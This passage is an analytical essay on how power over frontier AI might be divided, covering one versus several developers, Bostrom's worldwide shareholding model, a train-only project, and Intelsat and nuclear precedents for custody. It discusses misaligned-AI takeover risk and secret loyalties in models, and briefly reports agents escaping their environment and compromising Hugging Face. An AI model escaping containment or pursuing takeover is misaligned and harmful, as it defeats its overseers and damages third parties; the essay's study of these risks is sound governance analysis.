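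A more hopeful view is that the technology will spread. *All Watched Over*, an essay from July 2026, compares today's large, expensive AI systems to the IBM mainframes of the 1960s, which came before small, cheap personal computers. The comparison is better evidence that many people will have access to AI than that many developers will build frontier systems, since owning a personal computer never enabled anyone to build the fastest machine of the day.

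In *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024) offers an explanation of why the leaders of a single project might want to abandon its checks. The title refers to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings* that gives its owner enormous power and corrupts anyone who uses it, though Cotton-Barratt doesn't think AI is corrupting in itself. He thinks people behave well partly because they depend on others who are about as powerful as they are, and that overwhelming power would insulate them from that pressure. He thinks the same is true of organisations, and that a project with this much power would attract people who wanted to control it.

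He also objects to such a project even if its leaders stay kind, because everyone else would live at their mercy. He compares this to being a slave with a benevolent master. He considers it legitimate to gain influence by selling goods or persuading people, but not to suddenly gain the power to take over the world, even if most people end up happy with the result. He calls the essay deliberately one-sided and allows that a single project might still be the best option. He also doesn't think a few competing projects would be entirely safe, because they might collude.

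### What Hadshar and Davidson concede

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that one Western project would probably be worse overall than several, because it would concentrate power. They are more confident that the answer is very unclear, and they think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

Some proponents of several competing developers accept that a single project would reduce racing among Western developers, but they expect the benefit to be modest. Regulation could also restrain a race, and competition can sometimes improve safety, for example when companies scrutinise each other's systems or publish safety research to look responsible. A single project could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling Western chips might give the United States a longer lead and more time to pause, but China might respond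 by pooling its own. The leaders of a project founded to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause, however far ahead they were.

Bureaucracy could also slow the project down. Hadshar and Davidson count this as a disadvantage because it might shrink the American lead. John Wentworth, who commented on the paper, thinks the slowdown would be very large and is the most important consideration. He gives the example of nuclear fusion, blaming decades of slow progress on one group that won most of the government funding for a single type of reactor. Others replied that fusion first needed better magnets, materials and electronics. If Wentworth is right about AI, a single project might appeal to people who want more time for safety research because it would be slow, whereas the usual argument is that it would race ahead and then pause.

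Hadshar and Davidson think that a single project's weights would be harder to steal, but that other countries would try harder to steal them. In one commenter's example, which used invented numbers, a thief has a 50% chance of success against a single project and a 33% chance against each of three, so the chance of at least one theft from the three is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. A reply on behalf of the paper argued that what matters is whether each project is secure enough, and that the US government could probably protect between two and five projects to a high standard. That estimate is a judgement about government competence, and Hadshar and Davidson say they are not security experts.

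They also describe a case in which a single project would spread power. If competition between American companies would put the United States far enough ahead to dominate the world, a slow, centralised project might leave China powerful enough to prevent this. They give this possibility little weight because many things would have to be true at once.

### How much of this applies to a joint project

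Hadshar and Davidson were writing about a project closely tied to the US government, so their argument applies only partly to a treaty body run by several states. Their point about the loss of rivals applies in full, because a joint project that banned frontier training among its members would remove competitors in all of those countries. They accept that centralisation would concentrate power more if developers were spread beyond the United States. The member governments would still have good reasons to expose wrongdoing, but they might lack the expertise, because the engineers who could recognise a secret loyalty would probably work for the project. Members could partly solve this by employing their own expert inspectors, although inspectors who never build frontier systems may struggle to keep up with people who do.

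A project run by several governments would lose commercial pressure as fully as one run by a single government. MacAskill's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI" includes a promise of API access for countries in good standing, and its investors would want a return. But the project would have no rival to lose customers to if it sold old models at high prices and kept the new ones for its members. Access would therefore depend on a promise, whether from one government or nine.

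The merger with a single government, by contrast, depends on how far one member dominates the project. In World A, the project belongs to nine equal states, so no president or prime minister could direct its AI alone. Forethought's Intelsat plan is closer to the case that Hadshar and Davidson fear, because the United States could make everyday decisions alone.

Their claim about policy and survival also needs adjusting. The checks in a treaty are a matter of policy, but several governments would have a strong interest in enforcing them, because a member that lost its veto might lose much of its independence. That makes a treaty more durable than a charter one government writes for its own project. But the members' means of enforcement, such as withholding chips, could become less effective as the project grew more powerful. Rival developers face a similar problem if one of them gets far enough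 ahead.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar was sceptical of an AI version of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, and worried about international bodies that would put all AI development in one institution. She was more enthusiastic about the Intelsat model. Cotton-Barratt thinks a large coalition would be better than one company or country, but that it would still lack legitimacy without the consent of its citizens, which would be hard to obtain if AI were advancing quickly.

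Some readers asked why Hadshar and Davidson had not considered one global project. A reply defending the paper conceded that the case for combining American and Chinese development was probably stronger than that for combining American companies, because the US government can regulate a race between its own companies but not a race with China. The main obstacle was that the two countries seemed very unlikely to agree. Another reader expected governments to spy on the shared project and put more effort into their own secret projects.

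### Objections about safety and control

The most serious objection to having several developers is that each one might build something catastrophic. One commenter compared developing an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains both aligned and misaligned systems. The commenter thinks attackers have an advantage over defenders, so a single misaligned system could be enough to cause a catastrophe. If each project had an independent 5% chance of producing a misaligned system, the chance of at least one would be just under 10% with two projects and about 26% with six. The risk would grow with the number of projects even without a race, and a race would increase it further by giving developers a reason to cut corners.

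Hadshar replied that more projects also mean more attempts to solve alignment, and that a misaligned system would be less dangerous in a world that also contained powerful aligned ones. Davidson went further and argued that one responsible developer could change how all the others behave. That developer might share a solution to alignment, show by experiment that standard training produces AI that seeks power, or show that safe methods can compete commercially. He would rather have five projects of which two had solved alignment than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The commenter doubted that companies would give such valuable knowledge to their competitors.

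Davidson thought that for the next few years one good developer would help more than one bad developer would harm, but that this could easily reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons. A later comment defending the Forethought paper expressed more worry about races and concluded that two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six. A second project provides a rival that can expose wrongdoing and attract dissatisfied customers. Each further project adds less of this benefit but still adds risk. The 5% calculation overstates the added risk if developers use similar methods and would fail in the same way, but in that case extra projects also add fewer new chances to get alignment right.

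Economic theory gives some support to the worry about corner-cutting. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that choose between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Consolidation can improve welfare in some of the situations modeled, but so can regulating resources or giving firms ways to commit to caution. The model therefore gives a reason to limit a race, but it does not show that only one developer should remain.

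Developers have begun to share the concern. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). By then, OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised the company Hugging Face. The pause is evidence that a company can slow down during a race, at least after something has gone wrong.

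*Could a company overpower nations?* reaches the same dilemma from the opposite starting point. Keeping several companies at the same level might stop any one of them from gaining unaccountable power, but a closer race leaves less time for alignment, and the balance would be hard to achieve.

Another reader objected that the comparison assumes people will stay in control. If a misaligned AI takes over, it hardly matters how many companies or governments used to share power. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, which they acknowledge is lower than many estimates, and they have not modelled how to weigh this risk against that of dictatorship. The reply was that even someone with a much higher estimate should hesitate to support a single Western project, because it could intensify the race with China and so make a takeover more likely. This is a fair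 argument against a single Western project, but it would be weaker against a joint project that included China.

Beren Millidge argues in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) that the number of AI systems also affects whether people can keep control. If one system becomes dominant, its makers have to align it correctly on the first attempt. With many systems of similar strength, people could learn from failures, and the systems could form coalitions against any one that tried to dominate. Millidge also warns that competition among many systems could gradually erode their values, and that they might fail to coordinate. His argument depends on no system getting far ahead, which competition between companies also requires.

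Even if people stay in control, there may be as few of them as in World B, where one person runs each company. A company can run a million copies of a model, and all of them might follow instructions that its chief executive approved. Rivals could limit what each chief executive could do to the outside world, but not how he or she ran the company. Competition therefore does more to stop one person from controlling all frontier AI than to stop one person from controlling each system.

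According to *The concentration of power in AI labs*, the writer Alex Chalmers argues that decentralisation works only within a framework that can coordinate the participants, set boundaries and step in when something goes wrong. Hadshar and Davidson similarly describe a good version of competition in which developers might need a central body's approval before training significantly more capable AI. Such a body would hold much of the decision authority over frontier AI without building any itself, and its voting rules would matter almost as much as those of a joint project.

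## The case for dividing a project's functions and ownership

Supporters of division think the number of projects matters less than whether the same people build a system, decide what it may do and sell it. If each job went to different people, a single builder might be safe enough, because it could not easily use its position to control everything else.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar have argued for keeping several developers, but Davidson has also sketched a way to divide the work, in which a single project would train models but could not sell them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom would divide the ownership instead, leaving development to companies that people and governments all over the world could own.

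### A project that may only train models

Davidson calls his design a "Pre-Training Project". Only this project would be allowed to increase the effective compute that goes into pre-training in the West. (Effective compute counts better methods as well as extra chips.) The project would also test its models for catastrophic risks. It could do post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful one, but only as much as these tasks required.

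More than five companies would then take over. They would adapt the model for particular uses, build software around it, turn it into products and sell API access. They would also test whether it was safe for each use. The project could not do any of this commercial work, and outsiders would monitor the project closely.

Davidson thinks this might combine the advantages of one project with those of several. Western developers would no longer cut corners to train a bigger model before their rivals, although the race with other countries could continue. The project could not steer the technology towards its own benefit, charge the public monopoly prices, or use its profits and its superhuman AI to lobby politicians and sway public opinion.

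Capability would be as concentrated as in World A, with one independent builder and a Herfindahl index of 1. The companies would keep engineers who understood frontier models, which might help one of them resume training if the ban ended, but adapting a model is much easier than building one.

Decision authority would be more divided. People could use AI for a given purpose only if the project released a suitable model and at least one company offered that use. If there were six companies, the project could block a use entirely by withholding the model, but the companies could block it only if all six refused. The companies would therefore be a weak check on harmful uses that make money, and most of the protection against catastrophe would come from the project's own tests.

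Competition among the companies should give the public wide access to whatever models the companies received. But the project would be their only supplier, so competition among them would not make it release its newest model any sooner. Somebody would also have to set the price the companies paid. If the project could charge them as much as it liked, the public would still indirectly pay monopoly prices.

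Davidson acknowledges that more work is needed to see whether anyone could limit the project's power this way. One difficulty is that the post-training he allows includes making AI agents that do AI research. During an intelligence explosion these might be the most valuable systems in the world, and the project could run huge numbers of them internally. The ban would cover products and politics but exempt the activity most likely to give the project an overwhelming lead. Removing the exemption would make the project safer, but a foreign rival that used such agents might then overtake it.

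The ban would also depend on policy, the weakness Hadshar and Davidson see in every check on a single project. But the six companies would have a strong interest in defending the ban, since they would lose their business if the project started selling to the public.

The design might make secret loyalties easier to find, because the companies would have a commercial reason to inspect the model they all relied on. If they received the weights, they could also study the model's internals, which rival developers could not do. However, any loyalty they missed would end up in all six companies' products, and each extra copy of the weights would be another one that thieves could steal. The project could instead keep the weights and let the companies adapt them on its servers, but then it could cut off any company that caused trouble.

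### Companies that the whole world can own

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government rules and sell shares to investors worldwide. He considers the present situation a rough version of this model, so he is partly arguing against change, especially against nationalising AI companies.

In his main example, a company called AGI Corp sells shares on a stock exchange to individuals, pension funds, charities and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds). Rival governments and their citizens can buy shares too, perhaps up to 20% per country. The US government sets safety rules and can stop a product or halt development. It also promises not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell.

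This example has only one developer. Governments could help it get ahead by subsidising it, letting it buy its competitors and restricting their access to chips. In another version, several companies would compete without these privileges. Bostrom takes no position on which version is better, because the answer depends on whether AGI is more like an ordinary technology, where competition usually helps, or so dangerous that the leading developer needs time to pause.

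He gives several reasons to prefer shareholding to a new public body. Property law is well established, whereas a treaty organisation for AGI would be slow to set up and untested. Private investors could pay for much of the work. Rich and powerful shareholders would have a personal reason to oppose a government seizure, and foreign rivals who owned shares would have less reason to race or sabotage the project. He doesn't think owning shares would persuade America's rivals to abandon their own projects today, but it might make those projects smaller or less urgent.

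AGI Corp could also issue shares that earn the same profit but carry different numbers of votes. In an illustrative example, a class A share has one vote, a class B share has 10 and a class C share has 1,000. Anyone in the world might be able to buy class A shares. The other classes might be only for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and "key parties" could receive class C shares as founders. Bostrom suggests that the United States could also offer the right to buy class C shares to countries that helped it restrict chip exports to rivals.

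He would ideally like both profits and votes to be widely spread, but his illustrative numbers would allow some shareholders a far larger share of the votes than of the profits. If the company issued only class A and class C shares, the holders of class C could outvote everyone else with just over 1/1,001 of the shares, while receiving about 0.1% of the profits. A 20% limit on each country's shares would not prevent this unless it also applied to votes.

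If every share had one vote and the limit applied to a country's government and citizens together, the smallest group of countries with a majority would have three members and 60% of the votes. The share classes would therefore matter more than the number of shareholders. In a later version of the paper, Bostrom discusses an extreme case, the "golden share", which gives its holder a veto or the right to make certain decisions alone. He considers a government's golden share a form of soft nationalisation and a step away from his model.

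### The double veto

In replies to readers of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom describes the model as having a "dual veto structure". The company can refuse to develop or release a system it considers too risky, and the host government can forbid either step. A national project would need only the government's approval. If one person ran the company and one official spoke for the government, both would have to agree to proceed, and either could block. That is a stronger check than in World B, where one person can act alone, but much weaker than in World A, where six states must agree.

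The company's veto would be weaker if there were several companies because, as Bostrom acknowledges, if one turned down a profitable but harmful product, another might sell it. He says that anyone who wants both the government and the leading developer to have real influence therefore has a reason to prefer one company, or very few. The government's veto would not weaken in the same way, because it would apply to every company in the country. So the double veto works best when capability is concentrated, and adding competitors leaves the government with more of the responsibility for refusing.

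It also works only if the company and the government are independent of each other, and the US government already has many ways to control companies that matter to national security. It decides which of their employees may see classified information, places its own staff in defence contractors' factories and can use the Defense Production Act to make companies put its orders first. If the government could order AGI Corp to supply a system, the company's refusal might have little effect.

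Bostrom also expects ordinary regulation to be too slow during an intelligence explosion. He thinks the company and the government might need an unusually close relationship, with regular meetings or government representatives inside the company. This would help officials keep up, but the company and the government might then no longer have separate vetoes when a second opinion was most valuable.

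Public ownership could have the same effect. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that a US sovereign wealth fund take 50% of the stock of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to put them under democratic control. With one vote per share, the fund could block anything that needed a majority of shareholders, but it could not pass anything alone. Since the government also regulates these companies, it would have power on both sides of the double veto. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) agree with the senator about the danger of concentrated power and do not outright oppose taking stock, but think there are better ways to achieve his goals.

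One reader, a member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, objected that a double veto in a single country is still a narrow check. Bostrom had said that no governance model particularly addressed the danger of an AI trying to take over the world on its own initiative. The reader replied that an international halt would address it directly, and would give something like a veto to every country with nuclear weapons. Bostrom's model is an alternative to other ways of building AGI, and he had already accepted that it is not for people who want to stop AGI completely.

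### How equal worldwide ownership would be

Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to argue that his model would be fairer than a US national project. The coefficient is 0 if everyone has an equal share of something and 1 if one person has all of it. Calculating it involves ordering people from the smallest share to the largest, then plotting their running total, as a fraction of the whole, against the fraction of people counted so far. If the area under this curve is *B*, the coefficient is 1 − 2*B*.

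For the national project, he assumes that all Americans have equal influence and nobody else has any. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so the running total of influence stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then rises in a straight line to 1. The triangle under the line has an area of 0.042 ÷ 2, or 0.021, which gives a coefficient of 0.958, or about 0.96. More generally, if a fraction *p* of people share everything equally and the rest have nothing, the coefficient is 1 − *p*.

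For worldwide shareholding, he starts with a coefficient of 0.89 for all wealth, based on Credit Suisse data published in 2022. Stocks are more concentrated than other wealth. In the United States, for instance, the richest 1% own 54% of public stocks but only about 35% of all wealth. He therefore estimates a coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide shareholding, which would make it more equal than the national project.

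The figure for the national project follows directly from its assumptions, but the one for stocks is a guess and may be too low. If a fraction *q* of people own stocks and the coefficient among those owners is *g*, the coefficient for everyone is 1 − *q*(1 − *g*). Suppose a quarter of the world's people own stocks, directly or through pensions, and *g* is 0.8. The coefficient for everyone is then 0.95, almost the same as for the national project. It would fall to 0.92 if 40% of the world's people owned stocks. These inputs are invented, but they show how much the comparison depends on how many people own no stocks.

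Bostrom adds that taxes would increase his model's advantage, because governments in many countries would tax shareholders' profits and spend the money on people who owned no shares. This is a good point about income, but taxes would not give those people any votes.

The same method can also compare Bostrom's model with a joint project, although he does not do this. The nine founding countries in Forethought's Intelsat plan have about 9% of the world's population (roughly 340 million people in the United States and 420 million in the other eight, out of 8.1 billion worldwide). If everyone in the nine countries had equal influence, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.91, which is within Bostrom's range for stocks. If votes were split 52 to 15 between the United States and the other eight, as in the plan, and shared equally among the people in each group, it would be about 0.94.

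By this measure, a joint project of nine rich countries would be only slightly more equal than a national one, and perhaps no more equal than the stock market. But the ranking changes if we ask instead who could win a vote. In the table below, each government casts all its citizens' votes, and a simple majority wins.

| Who has the votes | Gini coefficient | Fewest who can win a vote |
|---|---|---|
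| US citizens, equally | 0.96 | 1 government |
| Nine founders, split 52 to 15 | 0.94 | 1 government |
| Nine founders, equally per person | 0.91 | 2 governments |
| The world's stockholders, on Bostrom's estimate | 0.90–0.92 | Depends on share classes and who casts the votes |
| Nine founders, split 52 to 15, plus 10 for everyone else | 0.80 | 1 government |
| One person with 51%, everyone else equally | 0.51 | 1 person |

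The row with a coefficient of 0.80 adds the 10% of shares that Forethought's plan reserves for countries in good standing. If these shares carried votes and were split equally among everyone outside the nine founding countries, influence would look far more equal than on the stock market, yet the United States would still have a majority on its own. In the last row, one person has 51% of the votes and everyone else on Earth shares the rest equally. The coefficient is only 0.51, but that person would win every vote.

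The Gini coefficient is a reasonable measure of who benefits financially, but it is misleading when applied to votes, because someone with 51% of the votes may decide everything, while 51% of the profits is only 51% of the money. The sufficient and blocking groups are better measures of who decides.

### Who casts the shareholders' votes

Even if many people owned shares with equal votes, they might not cast those votes themselves, because when people save through a fund, the fund's manager usually votes on their behalf. Bostrom cites a 2017 paper by Fichtner and colleagues, which found that the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together controlled about 25% of the voting rights in companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The figure is almost a decade old, but the problem does not depend on the exact percentage.

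Bostrom compares this with representative democracy, in which citizens also let a few people make decisions for them. The comparison is only partly convincing, because citizens can vote a representative out of office, while savers who dislike how a manager votes can usually only move their money. Members of a workplace pension may not be able to do even that.

Private investment can separate ownership from votes in a similar way. Wei Dai, who commented on the paper, turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first funding round. As Dai remembers it, investors would have bought their stakes through a special company, and its manager would have held all the voting rights. Dai points out that such a company can instead pass the votes to its investors.

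Developers have good reasons to avoid selling their shares directly to the public. They would have to reveal more about their work to competitors, and the founders might lose control. Bostrom suggests that a listed holding company could own a large part of a developer, so that the developer stayed private. The public could then share in the profits, but they would vote only on how to run the holding company. Its directors would decide how to use its influence over the developer, unless the company let its shareholders direct how it voted its stake.

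### Objections about wealth

The most obvious objection is that influence would follow wealth. One commenter called the ability to buy the most shares a terrifyingly arbitrary way to choose who controls such a powerful technology, since it requires no wisdom, compassion or commitment to the common good. The commenter also thought the model treats AGI mainly as a problem of sharing benefits, when the greater danger is that somebody gains power that nobody can check.

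Bostrom accepts that people in poorer countries would have very little influence each, but asks what realistic alternative would give them more. Governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people who cannot afford them, and could decide democratically how to vote those shares. Foreign governments could also regulate AI products in their own countries and put diplomatic pressure on the US government. If the company had a legal duty to benefit the public, they could sue it in American courts for neglecting that duty.

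This is a strong reply to anyone who prefers a national project or a company with a few private owners. It is a weaker reply to supporters of a joint project, which could give shares to countries that cannot afford to buy them, as Forethought's plan would.

Dai's main objection was that the model would legitimise a huge windfall for founders and early investors, who in Dai's opinion have made human extinction more likely. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against retroactively confiscating wealth from people who followed the existing rules. Governments could still raise taxes, for example with an extra 10% on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion, as long as the rates did not approach 100%. But a founder with class C shares could pay heavy taxes and still control the company. Another commenter proposed the more direct remedy of diluting or redistributing existing owners'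 shares so that a few early investors did not dominate the voting.

A related worry is that the arrangement would become permanent. Bostrom intends it for the period before full superintelligence, and hopes that people will afterwards have superintelligent advisers to help them design something better. The commenter who worried about arbitrary control replied that the most valuable company in history could protect itself from reform. MacAskill's temporary treaty has the same weakness but, unlike Bostrom's model, it at least sets a deadline for renegotiation.

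### Whether the host government would respect the shareholders

A host government could also seize AGI Corp. Bostrom admits that this would be tempting if the company made enormous profits and became essential to national security. Defence contractors protect themselves partly by putting factories in politically important districts, but an AGI company would probably create few jobs for its size, and the public might blame it for destroying many. He hopes that influential shareholders, data centres in several countries and shutdown keys shared among foreign governments would discourage a seizure.

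One commenter thought that foreign governments would never accept American assurances, because President Trump had made them worthless. Bostrom called this an overstatement, since international investors still wanted American assets and interest rates on 30-year US government bonds were not especially high by historical standards. He thought that if people still trusted American property law but had lost faith in other American promises, that would be a reason to rely on property law. Another commenter replied that they owned American assets despite having no faith in the country, because an American crash would bring down the rest of the world too. Demand for bonds is also weak evidence that the government would keep its promises about AGI, because repaying a loan is much easier for a government than leaving a decisive military advantage in private hands.

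Property rights are also weaker in some countries. *Open global investment comparisons and criticisms* gives the example of China, which limits foreign investment and has a lot of control over its companies. In reply to a similar comment, Bostrom said that this makes a Chinese version of his model less likely but no less desirable.

In the later version of his paper, Bostrom argues that American law protects shareholders better than it protects partners in a treaty. During the Second World War, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue their cooperation on atomic energy after the war unless both sides decided to end it, but the United States cut Britain off in 1946. Congress can override even a Senate-ratified treaty by passing a later law. By contrast, the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires due process and fair compensation when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders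 can enforce this in American courts. Bostrom acknowledges exceptions, including the losses of Japanese Americans during wartime internment and the freezing of foreign assets in emergencies.

But a right to compensation doesn't prevent a seizure. The government could pay AGI Corp's shareholders a fair price and take away all their votes. One of Bostrom's own examples of a broken treaty is the US military's seizure in 1876–77 of the Black Hills of South Dakota, which the treaty had guaranteed to the Sioux. The Supreme Court awarded them $100 million in 1980, but they have refused the money because they want the land. A foreign government that had bought shares to influence how AGI develops would be in much the same position, because compensation would return its investment but not its vote.

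## Whether voting rights bind the party that holds the models and data centres

A member of a joint project could lose its vote in the same way as Bostrom's shareholders. Nine governments might agree that no model may run unless six of them consent, but the models would be in data centres on some member's territory, and that member could send in soldiers to seize them.

Each of the main views on power over AI therefore depends on a belief about custody of the models and data centres. Supporters of a joint project must believe that a member with custody would obey a vote it had lost, because it still needed something from the other members or could not run the machines without them. Supporters of competition must believe that custody will stay divided, with each developer keeping its own weights and no host government collecting them all. Supporters of worldwide shareholding must believe that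 courts can restrain a government able to take a data centre by force.

Nobody has tested these beliefs on AGI, but governments have shared authority over other technologies while one partner or one company had custody of them. The fullest example is Intelsat, the satellite organisation that MacAskill's plan is named after.

### Intelsat: authority moved before custody

Power over Intelsat's satellites spread in stages. Many countries could use the system within a few years of its founding in 1964. Decision authority moved away from the United States in 1973, and custody of the satellites had also moved by 1979. Other organisations built serious rival systems between the 1970s and the 1990s.

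The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up Intelsat to own and manage a single global satellite system. Members owned the satellites jointly, in proportion to what they had paid, but an American company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), ran them. Congress had created COMSAT in 1962. COMSAT also cast the American votes on the committee that supervised it.

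Those votes were a majority, so the United States could always win an ordinary decision alone. Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), the official British text of the founding treaty, lists the American share as 61.0%. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives 60.1%, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%. Newcomers could take up to 17% of the votes, and everyone else's share would shrink in proportion, so the American share could fall to 83% of its starting figure. That is 50.6% for a starting share of 61.0%, but only 49.9% for 60.1%, so the treaty's figure fits the guarantee better.

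Fourteen kinds of decision needed wider support, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches and the price of using the system. To pass one, a group needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the share of the largest member, the United States. The other members held only 39 points in total, so the United States could block any of these decisions alone. Under the original shares, the smallest group that could pass one had three members: the United States, Britain with 8.4%, and either France or West Germany with 6.1% each. When the United States supported a decision, at least five other members had to withhold their support to stop it.

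For some decisions about setting up the first global system, the extra 12.5 points fell to 8.5 if the committee had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 points between them. The European members could therefore delay a launch for two months if they all refused, but they could not stop one that those three countries and the United States supported. Forethought reports that American negotiators had insisted on including the three as a counterweight to the Europeans. The three also had just enough votes to form a quorum with the United States, so the Europeans could not prevent a meeting by staying away.

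In practice the committee made most decisions unanimously. This may mean that COMSAT took its partners' views seriously, but members who expect to lose a vote also have a reason to settle beforehand. Unanimity is therefore weak evidence that the rules would have constrained a determined American government.

The Europeans accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The 1964 treaty set 1 January 1970 as the target for permanent arrangements, but the old rules stayed in force until the new ones were ready in February 1973. The United States therefore kept its majority three years longer than planned. A similar delay to the permanent arrangements in MacAskill's plan could matter much more if AI were advancing quickly.

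The permanent treaty greatly reduced American authority. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), the text that the United States registered, limited each governor to 40% of the votes on the new board and divided any excess equally among the other governors. An important decision needed either four governors with two-thirds of the votes between them or all but three of the governors, however few votes they had. On a board of 20, the second route required 17 governors. An American governor with 40% of the votes could block the first route alone but needed three others to block the second, so the smallest group that could block a decision rose from one governor to four.

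Custody of the satellites moved more slowly. COMSAT kept running them under contract for six years after the new treaty took effect. At first, Intelsat's secretary general could observe COMSAT's major contract negotiations but could not take part in them or supervise the company. The treaty required a director general who could supervise COMSAT to take over by the end of 1976, and Intelsat's permanent management to be fully in place by early 1979.

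So a custodian can lose its majority and still hand over the machines on schedule. That is encouraging for supporters of a joint project, but the other members did not force the United States to accept the change. The new treaty could take effect only if countries with at least two-thirds of the old voting shares joined it, and the United States still had more than half, so the treaty needed its consent, which it gave. Forethought explains that American officials had expected from the beginning to lose their majority and were willing to trade later influence for speed and control over the early choices, such as which orbit to use.

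The US government also had a monopoly on the rockets that launched the satellites, which the votes did not cover. Under the 1964 treaty, members could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only for the shared system, and the arrangement excluded launch technology. In 1974 the United States launched the first of two Franco-German satellites, Symphonie, on condition that their owners did not use them to compete commercially with Intelsat. European governments' votes in Intelsat did not help them, because Intelsat did not make the decision to launch. They responded by putting more effort into their own rocket, Ariane.

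Capability spread largely outside Intelsat. Under the 1971 treaty, a member that wanted to build a separate international system had to consult the other members, who could only make recommendations. Intelsat faced competition from national satellites by the 1970s, from regional systems in the 1980s and from fibre-optic cables in the 1990s.

Access to Intelsat was wide almost throughout. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the system reached global coverage in 1969, in time for some 500 million people to watch the moon landing. Membership grew from 19 countries in 1964 to 109 in 1983. The permanent treaty required Intelsat to charge every customer the same rate for the same kind of service. Forethought notes that when competition later lowered prices in rich countries, this rule lowered them in poorer countries too.

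Governments privatised Intelsat in 2001 but kept a treaty body, ITSO, to ensure the new company served every country without discrimination. ITSO has 149 member states but owns no satellites. Its main leverage comes from orbital positions and radio frequencies, which the company needs and the member states regard as their common heritage. Under an amendment in force since 2012, if the operator gives up those frequencies, misuses them or goes bankrupt, the governments that registered them may authorise only a successor that accepts the same public duties. The satellite company SES bought Intelsat in 2025, and ITSO now supervises the combined business. ITSO's own description of these formal powers doesn't show how an operator with a strong reason to defy them would behave. But the powers show how a legal right can bind a company that owns the machines, by controlling something the machines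 need to work.

### Why satellites are a weak guide to AGI

The holder of an AGI might not need its partners as COMSAT did. An American satellite could carry a call to Paris only if France had a ground station or let somebody build one, so a company that seized the whole system would have had no one abroad to relay calls to. But an AGI that could do research, write software and plan military operations might be worth most to a government that kept it for itself.

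Armed forces also had their own satellites, so Intelsat never held the most sensitive systems. Its permanent treaty excluded military uses from the specialised services it allowed. If AGI is one general system with both civilian and military uses, the members of a joint project could not exclude the dangerous part so easily.

Intelsat's smaller members benefited because everyone expected the American technical lead to shrink. The United States therefore had good reason to trade away some of its future influence while it could still get a lot in return. A country that expected an intelligence explosion to increase its lead would have the opposite incentive.

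Under the 1964 treaty, a member could leave Intelsat with three months' notice, but it would have lost its place in a worldwide network. A member that left an AGI project after the decisive model was finished could keep any data centres on its territory.

Forethought argues that the differences do not undermine Intelsat as a model and that some of them help. The United States depends on its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites because it needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories, which gives the allies more bargaining power. But Forethought adds that this dependence might end once the United States owned enough chips to develop AGI. It also leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member that had gained a decisive advantage. This is the most important question for a joint project, and Intelsat's history does not help answer it because no member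 ever had such an advantage.

### Two nuclear arrangements

Nuclear technology is a closer match in one respect, because seizing it could change the balance of power. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo in 1970 to enrich uranium together with gas centrifuges, which can make fuel for power stations but also material for bombs. A joint committee of the three governments supervises the partners' company, which became Urenco, and makes its decisions unanimously.

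Urenco divided physical control as well as votes, since each of the three countries came to have a plant on its own territory. No partner has seized the business in more than 50 years, but the temptation was fairly small. Britain already had nuclear weapons, and the other two relied on American protection and had promised not to acquire any. Urenco is good evidence that unanimous control can last among friendly governments, but not that it could last when a partner stands to gain something as valuable as AGI.

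Urenco's history also shows that voting rights give no control over stolen copies. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home in the 1970s, and Pakistan used them in its nuclear weapons programme. The British, Dutch and West German governments kept their votes and their plants, but they had no say over what Pakistan did with the designs. Stolen model weights would be easier to use than stolen blueprints, because a thief with enough chips could run them without building anything.

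Under NATO's nuclear sharing arrangements, the United States keeps custody of the nuclear bombs it stores at air bases in several European countries. American troops guard the bombs, and allied pilots train to deliver some of them in a war. According to NATO's public account, such a mission would need political approval from the Nuclear Planning Group, in which allied governments sit, and authorisation from the American president and the British prime minister. A host country could also refuse to let its aircraft fly.

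The host can refuse the use of its own aircraft, but the United States also has submarines, missiles and bombers that do not need the host's help. A joint AGI project could have the same flaw if members had a veto over the shared model but the strongest member also had a comparable model elsewhere.

The more useful precedent is the coded lock on American nuclear weapons in Europe. Around 1960, American officials worried that an ally might take one of the bombs, which were lightly guarded on allied bases. In 1962 President Kennedy approved the locks, called permissive action links. A host that overpowered the guards would then have a bomb it could not readily use. The concern has not gone away. During the attempted coup in Turkey in 2016, the authorities cut off outside power to Incirlik air base, where experts believe the United States stores nuclear bombs, and arrested the base's Turkish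 commander.

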